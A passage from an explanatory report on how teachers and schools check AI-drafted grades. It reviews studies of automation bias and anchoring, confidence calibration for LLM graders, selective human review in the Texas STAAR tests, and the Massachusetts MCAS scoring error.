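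Swanson replaced automatic return with a review screen. The AI drafts every grade and comment, and he can edit, override, reject or return them. If the software works as he describes, no grade reaches a student until he has acted on it, so he has a chance to stop a bad one and students know whom to hold responsible.

The screen doesn't guarantee that Swanson compares the grade with the student's work. He insists that review "can't mean glancing at a score and clicking approve", but nothing in his description suggests that the software enforces this rule. He can also return feedback "in one pass", so another teacher could use the same screen to approve everything. Reviewing 450 assignments would take seven and a half hours at one minute each, or an hour and a quarter at ten seconds each. Swanson calls the process fast but doesn't say how long it takes.

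He says that a few times the tool took off points for work it had missed, usually because a screenshot had cut off the edge of the page or the writing was too faint. The students came to him, and he gave the points back. He doesn't say whether this happened before or after he added the review screen. If it was after, his review missed the errors, though he could hardly have spotted work that only the student knew was missing from the picture.

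Swanson has noticed that students challenge the AI much more readily than they challenge him, and he considers this an advantage. Their challenges are a useful second check, at least on grades that are too low. One of his administrators asked that the syllabus disclose the use of AI and that Swanson regrade contested work by hand. Swanson advises schools to tell families that a teacher reviews the AI's drafts. This is honest if the teacher does review them, but it might make students more reluctant to object, because they would be questioning their teacher's judgement.

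### Earlier research on teachers' trust

Researchers were recommending something like Swanson's review screen before ChatGPT existed. A group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel trained software to evaluate open-ended biology answers in Hebrew, and its evaluations agreed closely with those of experts and teachers. Tanya Nazaretsky, then a doctoral student there, led two studies of how science teachers respond to such technology.

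*Confirmation bias and trust* (2021) gathered the opinions of teachers who had interacted with several kinds of educational AI. The teachers were reluctant to accept a recommendation that contradicted what they already knew about their students. They also expected the AI to be absolutely correct, even on open-ended questions that may have no single right mark.

Their reluctance could help or harm students. A teacher who knows a strong student is more likely to notice when the AI misreads that student's answer. But a teacher who expects poor work from a student may reject a high grade the student earned. Either teacher could sincerely tell an interviewer that she was adjusting the grade to the child she knows. Teachers who expect perfect accuracy may also dismiss a useful grader over disagreements they would accept from a colleague.

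In *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology*, Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022) developed a training programme for science teachers around an assessment tool called AI-Grader. The programme explained how the AI makes decisions, particularly compared with human experts, and how it could add to teachers' strengths without replacing them. These explanations could reduce teachers' concerns and improve their trust. The paper also recommends that teachers be able to review, modify and override an AI's recommendations before students see them.

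More trust is an improvement only if teachers trusted the AI too little beforehand. A teacher who leaves training more confident in the AI may keep more of its correct grades and also more of its wrong ones, as the Singapore teachers did when they saw its reasoning laid out in steps. Later work has continued to focus on trust, including *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance* (Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues, 2025), which studied how explanations affect it.

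Rigissa Megalokonomou, who co-authored the Greek experiment, argues instead for an emphasis on showing people "specifically how and when their judgment is likely to go astray" in EducationHQ's *Teachers more likely to trust AI than humans even when it's wrong*. To test either kind of training, researchers would have to count how many right and wrong grades teachers change with and without it.

### The errors teachers can't report

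Interviews are good for learning teachers' reasons and routines. A log wouldn't have shown why Swanson turned off a working feature, or that an English teacher used one AI to disguise the style of another. Interviews can also uncover problems that researchers didn't think to measure, such as students' confusion when a kind comment came with a low score.

Teachers' accounts can't measure sensitivity, the share of wrong grades a teacher catches, because she doesn't know about the ones she missed. A teacher who catches all five wrong grades in her class and one who catches five out of 50 can both describe five errors they found and sincerely say that they check everything. A teacher also can't report the right grades she changed to wrong ones, since she thinks of those changes as corrections.

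Teachers also have reasons to present themselves as careful. Best-practice guides call for a "human in the loop", as Education Week notes, and few teachers would want to tell a researcher that they had approved a class's grades without reading them. Wariness of AI doesn't prove careful checking either, since the Greek teachers were sceptical of AI grading and still left much of the error in a wrong grade uncorrected. Stated beliefs did help predict use of the tool in the Washington pilot, where teachers who believed in AI grading beforehand were more likely to use its feedback and let students see it, but this doesn't show how well they checked it.

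The Washington platform's logs recorded submissions, resubmissions and whether teachers used the platform to return feedback. In the median classroom, the AI graded 92.2% of the submitted work, but Tian and colleagues don't report how many of its scores teachers changed. They also don't track checking over time, and the pilot was probably too short for complacency to develop. The 19 teachers received 936 pieces of work, about 49 each.

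*CoGrader* (2025), a study of software for grading project reports, logged instructors' changes and found that they adjusted or overrode an average of 64.09% of the AI's scores and comments when using the software's reference metrics. By comparison, the Michigan teaching assistants changed 11.3% of the AI's judgements in FeedbackWriter. The CoGrader instructors weren't approving everything they saw, but the 64.09% figure includes changes to comments, which don't necessarily affect a grade.

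A record of why each mark changed is more useful. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compares human and AI marks on handwritten university exams. In a sample of 20 papers, differences of half a mark or more led to 19 recorded decisions. Eight moved the human mark towards the AI's, seven changed the AI's mark, three changed the human mark for a separate reason, and one confirmed the human mark. Five of the seven corrections to the AI's marks involved keyword matching, so a teacher with this record would know to recheck answers where the AI may have given credit just for a keyword. But this method needs a human mark for comparison and can't find mistakes that both markers made.

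A school could keep a simpler record by saving each AI grade and the final grade for a year. If teachers changed 10% of grades in September and 2% in March, they might have become complacent, or the AI might have improved. To find out which, someone would have to re-mark some of the work for which teachers had accepted the AI's grade, without seeing that grade. Neither the Washington study nor Swanson's account includes such a check.

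## How wrong AI suggestions change human judgement: experiments outside schools

None of the studies of teachers varied how much work it takes to change an AI grade, or counted how often a marker who had been right changed her mind after seeing a wrong AI grade. Researchers have studied both in other kinds of work, by asking people to check figures from company reports and pathologists to estimate how much of a tissue sample is tumour. In a third experiment, radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that was more accurate than most of them.

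### When correcting the AI takes more work

Grading software often makes it easier to keep an AI grade than to change it, because a teacher who disagrees has to enter a new mark and perhaps rewrite the comment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 people in the United States. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one type of emission, "according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, as in the Greek experiment. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type the right one.

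The people who had to type a figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures and missed more of the wrong ones (lower sensitivity, in the terms used for teachers). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, cites this result in a passage on automation bias. But the extra work also made people less likely to reject correct figures (higher specificity). In the raw results, the group with more work was slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), but a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics showed no difference.

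One explanation is that people avoid effort. Another is that having to supply a better figure makes them look at the table again and realise that the AI was right.

The value of this trade depends on how often the AI is wrong. Beck and colleagues scored people on the last seven tables, where four of the AI's seven figures were wrong, a far higher error rate than a school should accept. Suppose extra work raises the share of wrong figures people miss by three percentage points and lowers the share of right figures they reject by four. With four wrong figures and three right ones, the two effects cancel out. With 1,000 AI grades, 100 of them wrong, people would miss three more wrong grades but reject 36 fewer right ones.

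The real benefit might be smaller, because one unusual table may have affected the results. The AI's figure for BlackBerry was correct, but it looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and 79% of participants rejected it. If the extra work mainly discouraged people from rejecting this figure, it might protect fewer correct grades in ordinary marking.

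The kind of error seems to have mattered more than the extra work. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke a rule printed on the screen. The low mark for the seedling answer is this last kind of error, because a teacher can find it only by applying the rubric herself.

### Sceptics and enthusiasts

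A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. People with more favourable views missed more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, though sceptics rejected more of the right figures.

The Greek experiment did not establish whether the teachers who distrusted AI were the ones who deferred to it. Beck and colleagues collected participants' opinions of AI beforehand, compared individuals, and found that sceptics were more vigilant.

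This doesn't mean a school should try to make its teachers more sceptical. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Scepticism helps when most of the AI's answers are wrong, but with a grader that is right 95% of the time, habitually rejecting its grades would overturn many more correct ones.

Other attempts to change behaviour had little effect. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start were no better at checking later ones than those who saw three right figures. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy either, though the sum was small and most people couldn't win it. People spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged the figure correctly, so recording how long a teacher spends on each grade might not help much in identifying the errors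 she missed.

People checking emissions figures, like teachers checking AI grades, compare a proposed number with a source and a set of rules, then keep or reject it. But each emissions figure had one correct answer, while two teachers can disagree about student work without either being wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tutor's hint that one educator considers effective support and another considers giving away the answer.

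The participants were also online workers with no training in emissions accounting and little reason to care about the result. Experts may do better on their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found seven studies in which experts did tasks like those in their jobs. Four found no automation bias, and three found much weaker evidence of it than studies of other participants. But the Singapore teachers were experienced markers doing familiar work, and they still approved many of the wrong grades they opened.

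### Pathologists who gave up a correct answer

When a teacher approves a wrong grade, it is usually impossible to know whether she would have given the same grade without the AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, dealt with this problem by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images twice, first on their own and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates on the screen. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. The AI was a real system, highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

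The task resembles giving a mark out of 100 where there is a pass mark. Some genetic tests are reliable only if a sample contains enough tumour cells, and the researchers used a threshold of 25%. They counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of the threshold as the reference value, and counted a case of automation bias only if

- the expert's first estimate was on the correct side,
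- the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and
- the expert's second estimate was on the wrong side too.

For example, suppose the reference value is 20% and an expert first estimates 22%. If she then sees an AI estimate of 35% and changes her answer to 30%, she has replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Experts gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 38 of the 560 estimates they made with the AI, or about 7%. This rate can easily understate the problem, because the 560 include every case in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If a correct expert saw a wrong AI estimate in 200 cases, the rate among those cases would be 19%. If there were 100 such cases, it would be 38%. The 7% therefore can't be compared with the share of wrong grades that the Singapore teachers approved.

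In another 29 cases, an expert moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the correct side in agreement with the AI. More than half of the 67 changes that followed the AI across the threshold were therefore for the worse. Yet with the AI's help, the experts' average distance from the reference value fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. Grades could likewise become more accurate on average while more students end up on the wrong side of a pass boundary.

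No group made both sets of estimates without the AI, so the AI may not have caused some of the 38 changes. Experts often disagree about these percentages, and someone who estimates 22% one day could estimate 28% two weeks later. If the AI's estimate was also above 25%, the researchers would count the change as automation bias.

### How strongly the AI pulled on the estimates

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, using the distances between the expert's first estimate, her final estimate and the AI's:

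pull = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|).

A score of 0 means that the expert kept her first estimate, and 1 means that she adopted the AI's. If she first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40%, the score is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average score was 0.51. A second analysis, using a formula much like the one for the essay marker's revised mark, estimated that the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimates and 0.44 to the AI's.

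Both methods probably overstate the AI's influence. The first ignores the direction of the change, so an expert who moves from 30% to 20%, away from the AI's 50%, still gets a score of 0.25. In the second, the expert's and the AI's estimates are based on the same image, so an expert who was more careful the second time would tend to end up closer to a good AI estimate even if she never looked at the AI's estimate.

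Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was better than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was worse, so they seem to have discounted bad advice but not ignored it. Part of this difference would probably have appeared anyway, because the AI's estimate is more likely to be better when the expert's first estimate is poor, and a poor first estimate tends to improve on a second try.

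For half the images in each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases in 280 estimates in each condition. The experts' errors in those cases were larger under time pressure (27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases this could easily be chance. There is somewhat better evidence that time pressure increased anchoring, as the average pull rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A teacher with ninety answers left to mark faces a different kind of time pressure, because they can spend longer on one answer but have to make up the time on the others.

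More experienced experts relied on the AI less, and so did those who were more confident in their first estimates. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Relying on it less isn't always an improvement, because an expert who discounts the AI's bad estimates may discount its good ones too. A teacher's confidence in a grade she has just approved is weak evidence that she checked it well, since some of that confidence may come from the AI.

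### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better AI

The pathology results show how much weight experts gave to the AI, but not how much they should have given it. The right weight depends on how good the AI is, so 0.44 could be too high or too low. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared professionals' actual use of information with an estimate of the best use they could have made of it.

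In one experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays for signs of disease. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The reference answer came from the average assessment of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its estimates, the average distance between their own estimates and the AI's fell by 18.3%, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Most of them would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. Only 16% of those who answered a survey afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Offering some of the radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

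The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI's estimates helped when the radiologist had been unsure and when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely. They did harm when the radiologist had been confident that a condition was absent and when the AI's estimate was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. In a simplified form, the radiologist's final judgement is

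final odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b,

where the strength is the number by which the AI's estimate should multiply the odds that the condition is present. If b is 1, the radiologist gives the AI its full weight. The model that best fitted the data had a b below 1, which the authors call automation neglect. This is the opposite of automation bias.

If the radiologists' only mistake had been to give the AI's estimate too little weight, the AI could only have helped, because they would still have moved in the right direction. The harm came from also treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own, though both came partly from the same X-ray.

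An invented example from marking shows how a teacher could give the AI too little weight and still end up overconfident. Suppose she notices a missing sentence in an essay and puts the odds that the student has failed a rubric item at 3 to 1. The AI also judges that the student has failed. If she had seen nothing herself, the AI's judgement should multiply her odds by 4. But that judgement was based partly on the same missing sentence, so it should multiply them by only 1.5. If she multiplies them by a number between 1.5 and 4, she gives the AI less weight than its judgement would deserve on its own, but she is still overconfident.

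| How the teacher uses the AI's judgement | Final odds that the student failed the item |
|---|---|
| Allows for the shared evidence | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1 |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 3 × 4 = 12 to 1 |
| Treats it as independent, with half weight (b = 0.5) | 3 × √4 = 6 to 1 |

In the last row, the teacher gives the AI only half the weight that independent evidence would deserve, but her final odds are still too high because she has counted the missing sentence twice. If the AI had noticed something entirely different, she should have multiplied her odds by 4, and giving it half weight would have left them too low.

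This matters for review because a teacher and an AI that read the same answer and use the same rubric will often agree for the same reason. Telling teachers to trust the AI more, or less, wouldn't fix this. It might help more for the software to show which part of the answer each judgement was based on, as the Michigan system did, so that a teacher could see whether the AI had found anything she hadn't already considered.

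Clinical history did reduce the radiologists' average error, by about 4%. The AI had no access to this history, just as grading software usually has no information about what a class has been taught. But the comparison doesn't extend to everything a teacher knows. Unlike a patient's cough, which is evidence about what the X-ray shows, a student's illness may be a reason for sympathy without being evidence about the quality of the essay.

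Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's assessment with their own more effectively. The section "Checking only some grades: confidence labels and spot checks" covers whether schools could divide marking in a similar way.

### Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's

Software can require people to record their own answer before it shows them the AI's. The Michigan essay markers preferred this order. Researchers call this requirement a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance of the AI's answer and makes people think. Rosbach and colleagues suggest testing such designs in pathology.

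Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In their experiment, 199 people chose ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. One design required an answer before the AI's suggestion appeared, another made people wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. This supports making people think first, but the combined result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from requiring an answer.

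People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. If the same is true of teachers, requiring them to enter a mark before seeing the AI's might do least for those most inclined to accept whatever the AI proposes. Those teachers could enter a hasty mark just to see the AI's.

A later experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), directly tested the order of judgements with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read X-rays with the help of an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. Answering first therefore helped them resist some bad advice but also led them to reject some good advice. It would reduce errors overall only if it prevented more errors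 than it caused.

Judging first also doesn't ensure that people combine their own judgement with the AI's well. In part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then assessed the same patients with it. The results that show harm to radiologists who had been confident that a condition was absent combine this group with another 33, who had also read the same X-rays with and without the AI. But the software didn't prompt the radiologists to compare their first answer with the AI's and explain any change, so a stricter exercise that required this might work better.

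The value of making teachers mark work before they see the AI's grade probably depends on who is marking. It could help experienced teachers keep their sound judgements when the AI is unreliable. But the trainee teachers in China marked less accurately than the AI, so making them more attached to their first marks could have preserved more mistakes than it prevented.

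## Checking only some grades: confidence labels and spot checks

Agarwal and colleagues suggested that most X-rays should go either to the radiologist or to the AI, but not to both. Selective review divides marking in a similar way. The software returns grades with high confidence scores directly to students and sends the rest to a teacher. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a grade with a confidence score of 0.8 goes to the teacher. The labels in the Singapore study were only advice, and some teachers doubted them, but in selective review the score decides which answers a teacher sees.

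If low confidence scores identify the AI's mistakes, the error rate among the grades the teacher checks is more likely to be above the break-even point. She also has to grade those answers better than the AI, as the markers in China did. But if the confidence scores are unreliable, students will receive wrong grades that no teacher has checked.

### Measuring whether confidence is justified

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the grades are right, so that 80% of the grades with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the grades into bins by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right grades in each bin, and average the gaps:

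ECE = sum over all bins of (share of grades in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|.

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each grade's confidence with the outcome, which is 1 if the grade is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)².

A lower score is better on both measures, but they can rank AI graders differently. Suppose two AI graders mark the same ten answers and each gets seven right. Grader A has a confidence of 0.9 in five of its grades, and all five are right. It has a confidence of 0.5 in the other five, and two are right. Grader B has a confidence of 0.7 in all ten.

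| | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.5 × \|1 − 0.9\| + 0.5 × \|0.4 − 0.5\| = 0.10 | (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 10 = 0.13 |
| Grader B | \|0.7 − 0.7\| = 0 | (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21 |

Grader B is perfectly calibrated but useless for selective review, because its scores give no reason to check one answer before another. A school could return Grader A's five confident grades unchecked, and all five would be correct. The Brier score favours Grader A because it depends partly on how well the scores separate right grades from wrong ones.

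### Asking a model how sure it is

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* compares three ways of getting a confidence score from a language model that has to judge whether an answer meets a rubric item:

- Self-reported confidence: the model gives a number from 1 to 10 along with its verdict.
- Self-consistency: the model judges the answer five times, and the score is the share of votes for the majority verdict.
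- Token probability: the score is the probability the model gave to the word "yes" or "no" when it produced its verdict.

The researchers tested seven openly available models on three datasets: long chemistry explanations (RiceChem), short science answers (SciEntsBank) and answers averaging ten words about electrical circuits (Beetle). Self-reported confidence had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for self-consistency and 0.235 for token probability.

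The researchers point out that five votes give only a coarse score. The votes were unanimous 89.5% of the time, so the average confidence was about 0.97, but the models were right only about three-quarters of the time. That gap accounts for nearly all of the ECE. Self-reported scores did better largely because they were less inflated. The best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, mostly had scores between 0.7 and 0.9 and was right 74% to 79% of the time, depending on the dataset. A model could do fairly well on this measure by habitually answering "8 out of 10", much like Grader B.

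The researchers tested how well the scores separate right judgements from wrong ones using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right judgement has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.668 with self-reported confidence. Among the larger models, token probability separated right from wrong slightly better than self-reported confidence on two of the three datasets, so the method with the best calibration isn't always the best at finding mistakes.

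A school needs to know how many judgements the software could return without a teacher reading them. The figures below are for GPT-OSS-120B on the short science answers.

| Errors allowed among returned judgements | Returned without review | Sent to a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (about 21% are wrong) | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | about 20% | about 80% |
| 5% | 11.5% | 88.5% |

With a 10% error limit, the software would return 200 of every 1,000 judgements, of which up to 20 would be wrong. The teacher would check the other 800, of which about 24% would be wrong, compared with 21% of all the judgements. This would save her a fifth of the checking but do little to direct her to the mistakes. At the 5% limit, no model could return more than 19.5% of its judgements on any dataset. On the chemistry explanations, the larger models could return an average of only 3.8%, even at the 10% limit.

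Stronger models could return more because they make fewer mistakes. But the larger models in this test were consistently more accurate but not consistently better calibrated, so a school can't assume that a better grader also has better confidence scores. The limits also apply to single rubric items rather than whole answers. If an answer has four items, each with a 5% chance of a wrong judgement, and the errors are unrelated, about 19% of answers will contain at least one. The researchers advise setting the threshold from the scores each model produces, because a strict-sounding threshold such as 0.8 would let most judgements through.

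### Selective review in Texas

Texas uses selective review for written answers in its state school tests, known as STAAR. A scoring engine marks every answer written in English. In spring 2024, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the engine scored 9.7 million reading and language arts answers, and about 28% then went to human scorers. These included a random 10%, answers with the engine's lowest tenth of confidence scores, and answers with unusual features, such as vocabulary absent from the engine's training data. State officials distinguish the engine from generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026).

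The human scorers mark independently, without seeing the engine's score, so it can't anchor them. Their score is the one that counts. The Texas Education Agency found that the engine performed poorly on the low-confidence answers, as expected if the confidence scores work. However, the agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that these answers often fall on the border between two scores. People also disagree more about borderline answers, so some of the engine's apparent errors may be ordinary disagreement.

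School districts can also ask for a human to rescore a test, which costs $50 if the score doesn't change. Requests for the reading tests rose from 21,620 in 2025 to 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores, and KSAT reports that computers had originally given 58% of those scores and people 42%. People score only about a quarter of the answers, so their scores were over-represented among those the state raised. But people get many of the hardest answers, and districts choose which tests to challenge, so these figures don't show that people mark worse than the engine.

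This choice makes it hard to learn the error rate from rescoring. In Dallas, 34% of more than 5,100 challenged tests came back with a higher score. In the Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City district, 144 of 597 scores changed, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). Statewide, fewer than 0.5% of written answers on the reading tests changed score. The district figures are high because districts send in the tests they think deserve higher scores, and the statewide figure is low because most answers are never rescored.

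Districts also have no reason to challenge a score that is too high. The state itself now rescores essays at no cost when a test is one point short of the next performance level. This is a sensible use of markers' time, because a one-point error matters most there, but it doesn't catch students who reached a level only because their essays were scored too high.

### Wrong grades that nobody flags

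The most serious weakness of selective review is that it can miss wrong grades with high confidence scores. In the comparison of confidence methods, the model's five votes were unanimous much more often than its verdicts were right, so at least one in six of the unanimous verdicts must have been wrong. Asking a model the same question five times can reveal a mistake it makes occasionally, but not one it makes every time. A faulty rubric, the most common source of errors in the Singapore grader, would cause errors on every attempt.

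One way to find such errors is to compare students' grades with each other. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, propose that a second AI check should look through random groups of marked answers and flag:

- scores that don't match the rubric
- similar reasoning that received different marks
- low confidence
- comments that the student's work doesn't support
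- incomplete output

The software would then rank the flagged answers by the severity of the problem, its effect on the score and the grader's confidence. The instructor would approve or change each grade. The second rule could catch a confident mistake if the AI had graded the same argument differently for another student.

Sapkota and Murshed didn't test these rules, but they did test six AI configurations on 28 students' answers to seven questions from a university mathematics exam. Even the best configuration matched the human marks exactly on only 22% of answers. With so many differences, a list of flagged answers might include nearly all of them. The models were also too harsh when the instructions required complete justification. When the instructions allowed more partial credit, the average gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's exam totals and the human totals fell from 12.7 points to 8.0.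 Comparing students with each other could easily miss harshness that affects everyone equally.

A periodic audit, in which someone re-marks a set of finished work without seeing the original grades, can uncover a consistent bias. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, describe one at a US university, where 11 students took practice exams by typing answers to an AI interviewer. A second AI agent graded each conversation on four levels, from Excellent to Unsatisfactory. The instructor could read every transcript and override any grade, but he reviewed none during the semester because he was busy developing the course and no student asked for a regrade. This is more understandable because the grades didn't count towards the course.

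After the semester, a model from a different company re-graded the transcripts. Its grades exactly matched only 35% of the originals. The original system had rated 20 of 40 attempts Excellent, while the new one gave that rating to only two. Re-grading with the original model produced similarly low agreement, so the choice of model wasn't the main cause. The original system had updated its grade after each message, and it seems to have given students credit for points that the interviewer had drawn out of them.

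The audit showed that the gradings differed, but not which was right. Challen and Zilles each re-marked ten of the transcripts and agreed exactly on six. Their follow-up provides better evidence of a fault. They simulated a student who knew everything but volunteered nothing, and the system rated this student Excellent when the grade should have been the second-highest at most. They recommend regular audits, and for each fault found, adding a simulated student to a test set that the system must grade correctly before any change goes live.

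Students had little reason to complain about generous grades, so an audit was probably the only way to find this problem. Auditing just 40 attempts was enough because the two gradings disagreed on nearly two-thirds of them. Rare errors are much harder to find this way.

### The Massachusetts scoring error

In July 2025, an elementary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' essays in the state tests, known as MCAS, didn't match their scores. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article, reports that the teacher told the principal and district leaders, and that an assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread the three essays. She thought two of the scores were off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

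The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) had released preliminary scores so that districts could report problems. After the testing contractor, Cognia, learned of this problem, it investigated and had the affected essays rescored. DESE attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue that was resolved in early August and had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* also gives an average of one or two students per affected district, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten essays per district.

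The case is better evidence about spot checks than about language models. DESE doesn't identify the engine as a large language model, although the headline blamed AI. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, people first score thousands of essays, which then go into the automated system. Older scoring software also learned from human-marked examples, and the state had been discussing automated essay scoring since 2018 (Massachusetts DESE, 2019).

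In grades 3 to 8, the engine gives each essay its first score, and trained people read 10% of the essays as a check. In grade 10, every essay gets both a computer and a human score. If the 10% check had applied to all 750,000 essays and the sample was random, people would have read 75,000 essays, which would probably have included about 140 of the 1,400 with wrong scores.

But those 140 would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. If human readers and a working engine gave different scores to 20% of essays, the sample would contain about 15,000 disagreements, and that number could easily vary by 200 in either direction by chance.

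Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score 10% of the essays might not be enough. Doubling the sample would catch about twice as many wrong scores, but fewer than one in 500 of the essays read would have one. Sorting the disagreements by size might help more. If even a few dozen essays had gone from zero to six on a second reading, someone looking for large gaps could have noticed them. It isn't clear why the second readings didn't expose the fault, and a failure to look for large gaps is only one possible reason.

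The teacher in Lowell saw a group of surprising scores from the same school, which readers checking a random sample did not. A random 10% sample would have a one in a thousand chance of including all three essays, and even then three different people might have read them. The teacher may also have known what these students could usually write. Sending scores to teachers before they become final is therefore a useful addition to random checks, at least for catching scores that are too low.

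### Choosing which grades to check

A teacher with limited time will usually correct more errors by checking low-confidence grades than by checking at random. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 grades wrong, and 60 of those are among the 200 grades with the lowest confidence. The teacher has time to check 200 grades. She corrects 60% of the wrong grades she sees and mistakenly changes 5% of the right ones. Checking the 200 lowest-confidence grades would correct 36 errors and introduce 7, while checking 200 at random would correct about 12 and introduce about 9.

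| Grades checked | Wrong grades among them | Fixed | Spoiled | Wrong grades left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with the lowest confidence | 60 | 36 | 7 | 71 |
| 200 at random | 20 | 12 | 9 | 97 |

If she looks only at low-confidence grades, she can't tell whether the 800 she never opens contain 40 errors or 140. Checking a random 50 of those 800 would barely improve the grades, but it would give her a rough estimate of how many are wrong. With the 40 errors actually among them, there is still about a 7% chance that her sample would contain none. She should mark the sampled answers before she sees the AI grades, as the Texas scorers do, because anchoring could otherwise make the AI look more accurate than it is.

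Neither kind of check measures how well the teacher catches mistakes, but a school could measure this by planting wrong grades among the real ones and counting how many she changes. Massachusetts and Texas do something similar before marking begins, by making human scorers pass a test on answers with agreed scores. Those tests measure how well people mark on their own, though, and a teacher who does that accurately may still accept a wrong grade already on the screen.

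Planted grades also make it possible to estimate how many real errors remain:

wrong grades before review ≈ real wrong grades caught ÷ share of planted grades caught.

If a teacher catches 12 of 20 planted errors (60%) and 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which about 20 remain uncaught. This estimate is rough because the teacher's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would leave between about 8 and 47 real errors uncaught.

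The estimate is also reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. People checking emissions figures caught most swapped digits and similar errors but missed most figures that broke a written rule, so a school that planted only obvious mistakes would greatly overestimate how well its teachers review. The planted grades should resemble the AI's real mistakes, which the school can collect from its random checks. Teachers should know that the school plants errors, although they may then check more carefully than usual. The software must restore the correct grades before students see them.
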